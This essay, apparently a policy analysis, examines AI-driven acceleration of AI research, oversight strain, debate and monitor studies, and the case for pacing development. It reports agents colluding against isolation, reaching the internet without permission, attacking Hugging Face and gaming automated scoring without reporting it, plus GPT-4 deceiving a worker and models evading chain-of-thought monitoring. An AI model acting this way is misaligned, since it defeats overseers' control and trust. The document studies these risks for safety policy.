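The public part of the case rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

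The estimate also depends on which models are included. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger. But newer unreleased models continued the faster trend, which makes a one-time jump less likely.

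METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and says other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them. In informal polls, which METR treats as very loose evidence, employees said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. Even if that estimate is right, a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster still has to wait for chips to run them, and many of the extra ideas will fail.

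Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic's agreement with METR allowed the company to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could say where redactions affected its conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal", a problem that any agreement to slow down would also face.

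Anthropic's public statements were more reassuring than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

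The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic has promised to watch for a twofold speedup. Its threshold is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In early November, Anthropic stated in its share offering documents that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's comparison period runs to October 2025, when AI was already helping, so its twofold estimate does not exactly match Anthropic's definition.

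### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, saying its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

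These two accounts could both be right. Kavukcuoglu may have meant any use of AI to build AI, which is a looser standard than a measurable change in the trend. Research may also be getting harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. If so, AI could be contributing a great deal by keeping progress from slowing. Or things may have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview. In any case, Anthropic's acceleration is weak evidence about the whole industry, especially since METR's estimate was lower when it included other developers' models.

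Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, also found mixed results. Three of the four measures it studied showed faster progress, but they mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies have trained their models hardest and computers can check the answers. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. That measure had only about a year of data from before the current kind of model, so it might have missed a change.

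### Could the acceleration feed itself?

The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea of recursive self-improvement in 1965. Whether the process speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly research becomes harder.

A simple model makes the condition exact. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the total amount of research so far, both measured relative to today. Assume that A = R^r, so software quality doubles r times whenever total research doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research. Better software provides more or cleverer AI researchers on the same chips, so assume that research accumulates at a rate proportional to A, and therefore to R^r. To double A, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which takes time proportional to R^(1-r). Each doubling of quality therefore takes 2^((1-r)/r) times as long as the one before.

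If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last. Because the times keep shrinking at this rate, they add up to about nine times the length of the first doubling, at which point the formula gives infinite quality. Real software would reach some limit before then. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last, so AI keeps improving itself but ever more slowly.

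Research also needs experiments, which require chips. Suppose AI researchers and computing power matter equally, so that the pace of research is proportional to the product of the square roots of A and the available computing power. If the company gets no more chips, each doubling then takes about 26% longer than the last, even with r = 1.2. The table compares the cases, counting the first doubling as one unit of time.

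| Case | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2, software alone matters | 0.89 | 6.3 |
| r = 1.0, software alone matters | 1.00 | 10 |
| r = 0.8, software alone matters | 1.19 | 24.6 |
| r = 1.2, fixed chips matter equally | 1.26 | 35 |

Nobody knows r precisely. Researchers estimate it by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown, and both are hard to measure. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 analysis, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives a central estimate of 1.2 and a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes both the runaway case and one where progress slows quickly. r may also fall as the best improvements run out.

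The role of computing power is equally unsettled. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to data from four AI companies. Researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computing power in one model, but not in the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. However, this evidence comes from a company that is still buying more chips.

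Handing research to AI can raise the pace sharply even when r is 0.8, although the gains would then fade, so a twofold speed-up does not show whether r is above or below 1. To conclude that it is above 1, observers would need to see the acceleration itself keep growing after accounting for the supply of chips. In a talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson urged companies to track the pace of software progress for signs of this, and to use randomised trials as well as surveys to measure the productivity of employees who use AI.

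People can be a bottleneck too. If AI did 80% of the work ten times faster and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would run only about 3.6 times faster. However fast AI did its share, the overall speedup could not exceed 5 times. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has found that human code review now holds up its engineers, and it has added an automated reviewer that, in a retrospective test, would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. A company can remove a human bottleneck by giving the work to AI, but this slightly reduces how much people steer development.

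### Forecasts and doubts

METR's November assessment led several forecasters to expect full self-improvement sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by about 1.7 times, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario published by their group, the AI Futures Project. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than employ the world's best team without AI. In August, the member who expected this soonest had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Cotra notes that simple extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but whether it will is uncertain because r is uncertain.

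Sceptics point to work that the measurements leave out. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test from November 2026 in which six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index, attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks. Anthropic accepts that larger models and more data might never produce research judgement, in which case progress would stall until someone had a new idea. It considers this unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving. But the abilities that are easiest to measure are also the easiest to train, so their improvement is only modest evidence that judgement will improve too.

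Others question the companies' motives. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing" and "a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's June account, *RSI Is the New AGI* reports. A company that sells coding agents benefits when people believe those agents can transform research, which is a good reason to give less weight to staff polls and counts of lines of code. It is a weaker reason to discount METR's estimate, because METR's evaluators controlled their own conclusions, although Anthropic decided which evidence they could publish.

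In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI with goals of its own would have the same reason as people to fear a more capable successor that did not share those goals, and might therefore decline to build one. The argument depends on the AI also finding alignment difficult, since an AI that could reliably pass its goals on to its successor would have much less to fear. It also does not apply to most of the research described here, in which models improve other models because employees tell them to. If an AI did refuse, development might slow down without people having decided that it should.

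## Why does faster development weaken human oversight?

If AI development doubles in speed, the people who oversee it do not read, test or pass laws twice as fast. They can keep up only by adding people, checking less carefully or handing some of the checking to machines. Researchers who tracked one software company during a sharp rise in output found that it did all three.

### When there is more work than people can check

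Suppose a company has 20 reviewers who can each properly check 40 software changes a day, or 800 in total. If AI agents produce 1,000 changes a day, the reviewers can check 80% of them, leaving 200 unchecked. If the agents produce 2,000, the reviewers can check only 40%, leaving 1,200 unchecked, so doubling the output multiplies the number of unchecked changes by six.

Suppose also that one change in a hundred is harmful, that reviewers catch every harmful change they read, and that they pick what to read at random. Two harmful changes a day get through at first, and twelve after the doubling. The company could return to 80% by hiring 20 more reviewers. Or it could ask the existing reviewers to check 80 changes each, but in an eight-hour day that would cut the time per change from 12 minutes to 6. Reading only the riskiest changes would take less work, if someone can identify them in advance.

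He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied records of 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. Proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

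| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39% | 21% |
| An AI reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. This suggests that people had a fairly fixed amount of close attention to give and that most of the extra work did not get it, although a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

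This does not seem to have harmed the company. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught the errors, or much of the human review may never have caught many. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss some defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. A flat reversal rate is reasonable reassurance for a firm that sells customer-service software. It is much weaker reassurance for a frontier developer, whose worst case is a rare change that looks harmless, such as one that weakens a monitor, because developers would not reverse such a change unless they noticed the problem.

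Academic publishing has a similar problem. Kostakos (2026) writes in *Ignore the Writing* that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Reviewers used to take polished prose as a sign of careful work, but AI can now produce it with little effort. They have therefore lost a quick way to judge manuscripts just when they have more of them to read. Code reviewers probably lose the same signal when a careless change arrives with tidy notes and a confident explanation.

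### Work that people cannot judge

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that human supervision struggles when agents act too fast or work outside the reviewer's expertise. More time does not help a reviewer who cannot follow the work. Faster development also makes lack of expertise a bigger problem, because understanding a new system takes research, and the next system may arrive before that research is done.

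In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and that these results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. OpenAI has studied its models mainly by monitoring their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish that text in training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it.

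Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which the company does have to supervise. They are also getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do much more without writing any reasoning down. He hopes to repair the method, partly by combining it with readings of the network's internal activity, but he expects limited confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

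People at OpenAI still understand enough to be useful. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took the company's agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. But several teams had stopped holding office hours to solve researchers' technical problems, because agents now did much of that work. This saves time, but it may also remove one of the ways staff learn how their systems fail.

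Slowing development would give researchers more time to learn how to understand models, but this would help only if they used the time for that and if the problem can be solved. Some of the tools for understanding models also came out of capability research. As Pachocki points out, nobody could monitor a chain of thought until there were models that reasoned in words. A complete halt might therefore delay the next such tool, which is a reason to pace development rather than pause it, but not a reason to go at full speed.

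### Less time to test each model

He and colleagues date three Anthropic releases during their study to September 2025 (Sonnet 4.5), November 2025 (Opus 4.5) and February 2026 (Opus 4.6). Testers had two or three months with each model before its successor came out. The public model may also not be the developer's most powerful one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on a Thursday in September 2026 and revealed the following Tuesday that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

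The second of those Anthropic gaps was longer than the first, so release dates alone do not show that the gaps are shrinking. But capabilities now take less time to rise by a given amount. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, then by the end of a three-month safety study, the newest models have a time horizon nearly 80% longer than that of the model studied.

The tests are also getting longer. A developer can check in an afternoon whether a model will answer a dangerous question, but some behaviour appears only when many agents work side by side for days. Developers can save time by automating tests and by testing unfinished versions during training, but they still have to read the results and decide what to change. A company whose rival has just released a model will be tempted to rush those steps.

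### Laws that arrive late

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people know too little about its effects to regulate it well. By the time they know enough, businesses and habits have formed around it, and it is hard to change.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies the dilemma to AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the company expected that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons or behave dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have required pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that mainly required developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents.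 Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough to require outside testing and let the government block unsafe models. Earlier binding rules would have constrained Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge of whether they would have been premature, but the uncertainty he describes was real.

Amodei compares legislators to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. He accepts that legislators often have good reason to be slow, because governments should not use their grave powers hastily. But Congress can take several years to act, and he worries that early government measures are "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

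The harm from such a delay depends heavily on the pace of development. Suppose a law takes three years to go from first draft to enforcement. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will double ten times in those three years, and the law will first apply to models with horizons about 1,000 times longer than those its drafters had in mind. If each doubling took twice as long, there would be only five, and the horizons would be 32 times longer. Neither trend is likely to hold exactly for three years, but halving the pace would clearly reduce the mismatch by far more than half.

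Legislators can reduce the problem by giving an agency the power to update its tests without a new law. Amodei would model such an agency on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. But an agency can also become overloaded. Amodei expects AI to produce so many new drugs that regulators, who now typically take seven to eight years over a candidate, will not keep up without reform. He wants them to speed up because he thinks delay is the greater danger in medicine.

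### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several of these weaknesses appeared together at OpenAI while it was testing how well its models could attack software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that no person had directed. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored so that they could make their cheating pass as legitimate, and not, as early accounts held, to get the answers.

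The investigators found only three to six agents that considered telling a person about the misconduct, and none did, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They aimed most of their deception at the automated scoring. This makes the episode less sinister than some reactions suggested, but people failed to notice the agents for days even though they were hardly trying to hide.

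People had early signs of trouble weeks before AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on July 11. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand what this meant, and according to METR, OpenAI approved a restart of the experiments two days later. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19. OpenAI connected the two events on July 20 and made its involvement public the next day.

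OpenAI already had AI monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates, with hindsight, that the monitoring system it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Developers find it easier to catch an attack they have already studied. If the estimate is roughly right, OpenAI's decision about where to use its monitors contributed more to the failure than the technology did.

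OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, agents could continue while people investigated. The new rule lets people exercise authority through a decision they made in advance, which suits events that move too fast for them to meet and decide. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without any human action.

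METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, so its report cannot show how well they worked. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

### Can AI oversee AI?

The main counterargument is that AI can speed up oversight as well as development. If agents write twice as many changes, other agents can review twice as many. This already works for some tasks. Anthropic's automated checker stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. People also tend to trust machines too much, which is one reason to use an automated reviewer that does not tire.

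AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors are harder to supervise. Researchers call methods for supervising them scalable oversight. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI judges which answer is right. Researchers hope that a judge who could not find the flaw in an argument without help will recognise it when an opponent points it out.

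In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate helps people judge claims about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When asked beforehand, about half of the judges held a mistaken view of the general topic. A single AI adviser that argued for one side did not help. When the researchers combined several people's votes using weights, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

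Debate clearly helped these people, but individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's score rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The AI judges started with much higher scores than the people, so they had less room to improve.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) identified conditions under which an AI judge does benefit from a critic. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In these cases the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the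 other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but this drop in checking resembles the way people become less careful when a machine gives them advice.

Oversight also depends on how much more capable the system is than its overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) modelled weaker AI systems overseeing stronger ones in four games. It set the gap at 400 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, where the weaker player would expect to score about 9%. The overseer succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate but only 10.0% in a game about hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% and 13.5% in the other two. The rates fell further for more capable systems. These results do not show the odds for a real laboratory, but they suggest why pace matters even when AI does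 most of the overseeing. If each model is only slightly better than the last, a developer can use one it has studied thoroughly to watch the next. After a large jump, it has to choose between a trusted overseer that is too weak and a capable one that it does not yet trust.

### Who checks the checker?

A second AI checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of harmful changes. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same change 1% of the time. If they always miss the same changes, that rate is 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. If their misses have a correlation of 0.25, both miss the same change about 3.3% of the time.

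That correlation is realistic. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of models that judged the same claims, and cites earlier findings that more capable models make more similar errors. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers reduced the share of false claims that got past both checkers from 13.3% to 9.1%. The improvement came from better accuracy, since the errors were at least as correlated as before.

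AI can also help with peer review, but AI reviewers repeat each other more often than human reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Still, 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI, a large AI conference. In a survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, and 49.4% thought the AI reviews had missed something a human would probably have caught. A mix of AI and human reviewers therefore looks better than either alone, but human reviewers are already in short supply.

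METR ran into this problem in its own investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Three people had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to give most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

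The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they tended to take the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents in the group had approved the change.

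METR saw no sign that its analysis agents lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. It judged that without AI, the work would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. AI made the oversight possible, but people were less sure of the result than if they had read the records themselves. With more time, they could have read more of them.

Partial remedies include planting known errors to see whether an AI checker finds them, using checkers from different developers, and having people examine a random sample in depth. All of these take human time, and planted errors test only for failures that someone has thought of.

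### Pachocki's warning

*An Alien Mind* appeared on September 6, 2026, less than two weeks after the reports on the incident. Pachocki argues in it that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had already paused some training after the incident. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

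Pachocki's warning carries weight because it covers his own company and goes against its commercial interest in moving quickly. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the same week that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Neither man offers a measurement, and Pachocki does not specify how long "much longer" is or what evidence would justify returning to full speed.

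He also continues to steer OpenAI towards automated research, which he believes is the only way to stay at the frontier. He hopes an automated researcher will also work on alignment and monitoring, so the plan depends on people being able to check its results. He thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is defence. Models are becoming better than any human at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is only a short time to secure critical systems with the best available models before others use similar ones to attack them.

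## Is slower development worth what it costs?

About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease. If advanced AI could cure many of those diseases, any delay would mean that some people die whom it could have saved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), treats these deaths as the main harm of waiting. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. A patient may sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but the illness continues in the meantime.

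### What people give up by waiting

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, accepts much of this, although he wants development to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Slowing frontier AI development would not necessarily delay these benefits by the same amount. New drugs must pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world, so even Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly. Doctors and scientists could also keep finding uses for existing models. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argue that a temporary limit on automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, because companies could move staff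 and chips to applying AI in other fields. Rao (2026) goes further in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, using the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" to suggest that slower development could lead to faster progress overall.

A country that slowed down could also lose its military or economic lead if rivals carried on. How much it would lose depends partly on what the lead consists of. Derek Levine, writing in Asia Times, opposes slowing AI and argues that countries able to deploy it widely, such as China, may gain the strategic advantage. If he is right, having the best model a few months before rivals matters less than it seems, though it could still be decisive in cyberattack and defence.

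### Amodei's case for an extra year or two

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that current models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

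Amodei says he changed his mind because AI development has accelerated since about the summer of 2026 and because of the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would take adequate time to make each model safe, and embedded evaluators would confirm that they had.

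His account of 2023 is more convincing for alignment research than for government. The Future of Life Institute's letter that year also called for governments to develop ways to oversee AI. Officials can hire experts and set up an agency without a dangerous model to study. If they had started then, by 2026 they might have had the means to control the pace of development. There was also a little deception to study in 2023, though it was crude compared with the behaviour of the Hugging Face agents. In a test before its release, GPT-4 told a human worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots.

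Amodei's reasoning could also justify waiting longer, since researchers will learn even more from next year's models. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the system they intend to release. In his model, this research moves very rapidly for weeks or months and fast for about another year, then slows as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to speed up now and pause at the end, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

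That plan requires people to recognise the last safe moment and stop there, when the commercial and military rewards for continuing are greatest. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to start slowing down earlier, because it exposed failures that researchers can study in models that did limited damage.

Amodei's company might gain from a slowdown too. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the labs' calls for pacing may be sincere but notes that extra time would also help them strategically. This potential benefit is a reason to check how the companies use the time, but it does not make the time less valuable.

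### Can developers turn time into safety?

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much the answer depends on how effectively safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a laboratory that divides its chips among customers, capabilities research and safety research. In the model, a laboratory going at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way at that speed, a figure taken from a worked example by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project.

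A regulator in this model wants to keep the risk to about 1% a month without delaying any milestone by more than a year, in case a rival catches up. Keeping the risk that low requires enough safety knowledge to make the final AI system about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if every chip is used for safety research, so this would take about 17 months. The regulator has at most 30 months, including 18 months of development and the one-year delay. It therefore cannot meet both aims if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the model assumes.

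One workable plan is to put all the chips into safety research first and then follow the original development path. If safety research is just productive enough for a version of this plan to meet both aims, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is less hopeful than Amodei about what a year or two can achieve. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that many years of slower development are needed to make the risk very small, and that this probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate that agreement. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Both value time for safety work but disagree about how much the remaining problems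 require.

A delay may also slow AI progress by less than its stated length. Amodei has suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would gain only two or three days because other research would continue. Larsen and Dean (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026) estimate that a 15% cap on the computing power used for capability research, starting in January 2027, would gain about a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough, and would use it to set up a more durable arrangement. All these estimates come from one group's forecasts and are highly uncertain.

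### Would a delay only store up a sudden jump?

If companies stop developing better models while hardware and algorithms continue to improve, unused capacity builds up, which people in the field call an overhang. When the pause ends, developers can use all of it at once. Bostrom warns that AI might then advance explosively, in a world that has had no chance to get used to weaker systems.

Gan's equations allow a rough estimate of the effect of a one-year pause. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, and quadrupling it can be taken to double the speed of research. If developers did no capability research for a year and then returned to their usual habits, they would have four times as many chips, and research would be twice as fast when it resumed. Work that would have taken 18 months would take about 11, so the most capable model would arrive only about five months later than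 without the pause. Safety researchers would still have had an extra year, but everyone would have less time to react once development resumed.

Developers could avoid the jump by keeping to their original schedule. Gan calculates that after a year's wait, a laboratory could follow that schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half. Somebody would have to enforce that limit when companies most wanted to catch up. Companies might also accumulate chips more slowly during the pause, since they would have fewer uses for them, although demand from paying customers could make up much of the difference.

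Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a "blunder" to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position. He compares pacing to flattening a curve, with development speeding up or slowing down depending on how well institutions are coping. This reduces the overhang problem but doesn't remove it, because hardware can get ahead of research when research is limited, as it can when research is paused.

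### A break-even calculation

Let s be the share of the world's 60 million annual deaths that advanced AI would eventually prevent. If a year's delay postpones all of those benefits by a year, s × 60 million more people die. AI may also cause a catastrophe that kills all 8.2 billion people. The delay saves lives on average if it reduces the chance of that catastrophe by more than s × 60 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.73s percentage points.

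Delaying the whole rollout of cures by a year loses one year of the eventual benefit, whether the cures spread quickly or over decades. But if trials and hospitals set the pace of medicine, slowing frontier AI by a year might delay the rollout by less than a year, and the loss would be smaller.

| Assumptions | Fall in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death (s = 1) | 0.73 points |
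| AI would prevent half of deaths (s = 0.5) | 0.37 points |
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths (s = 0.1) | 0.07 points |
| Half of deaths, counting years of life | 0.09 points |
| Half of deaths, counting 1,000 years of future births | 0.02 points |
| Half of deaths, with a risk that delay backfires | 1.2 points |

Most people who die are old, so the row on years of life assumes that AI would give each person it saved ten more years, while each victim of a catastrophe would lose 40. If AI could reverse ageing, the people who died waiting for it would lose as many years as anyone else, and the threshold would return to 0.37 points.

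Extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born. At about 130 million births a year, that is 130 billion people over 1,000 years, and counting them makes even a tiny reduction in extinction risk worth a year's delay. Some philosophers object to counting them because they do not think that never being born harms anyone.

The threshold is higher if delay might not reduce the risk. The last row shows the threshold if the year has a 50% chance of reducing the risk, a 20% chance of increasing it by the same amount, and a 30% chance of having no effect. The delay then has to reduce the risk by 1.2 points when it works.

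The share of the extinction risk that a delay must remove to be worthwhile depends on the starting risk. With s at 0.5, someone who puts the risk at 10% needs a year's delay to remove about one twenty-seventh of it. Someone who puts it at 2% needs the delay to remove almost a fifth. At 0.1%, delay cannot be worthwhile on this calculation, because even removing all of the risk would save fewer lives than the delay would lose. People may disagree about pacing because their starting estimates are very different.

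### Growth against extinction

The break-even example leaves out money. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. He first imagines AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. He made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

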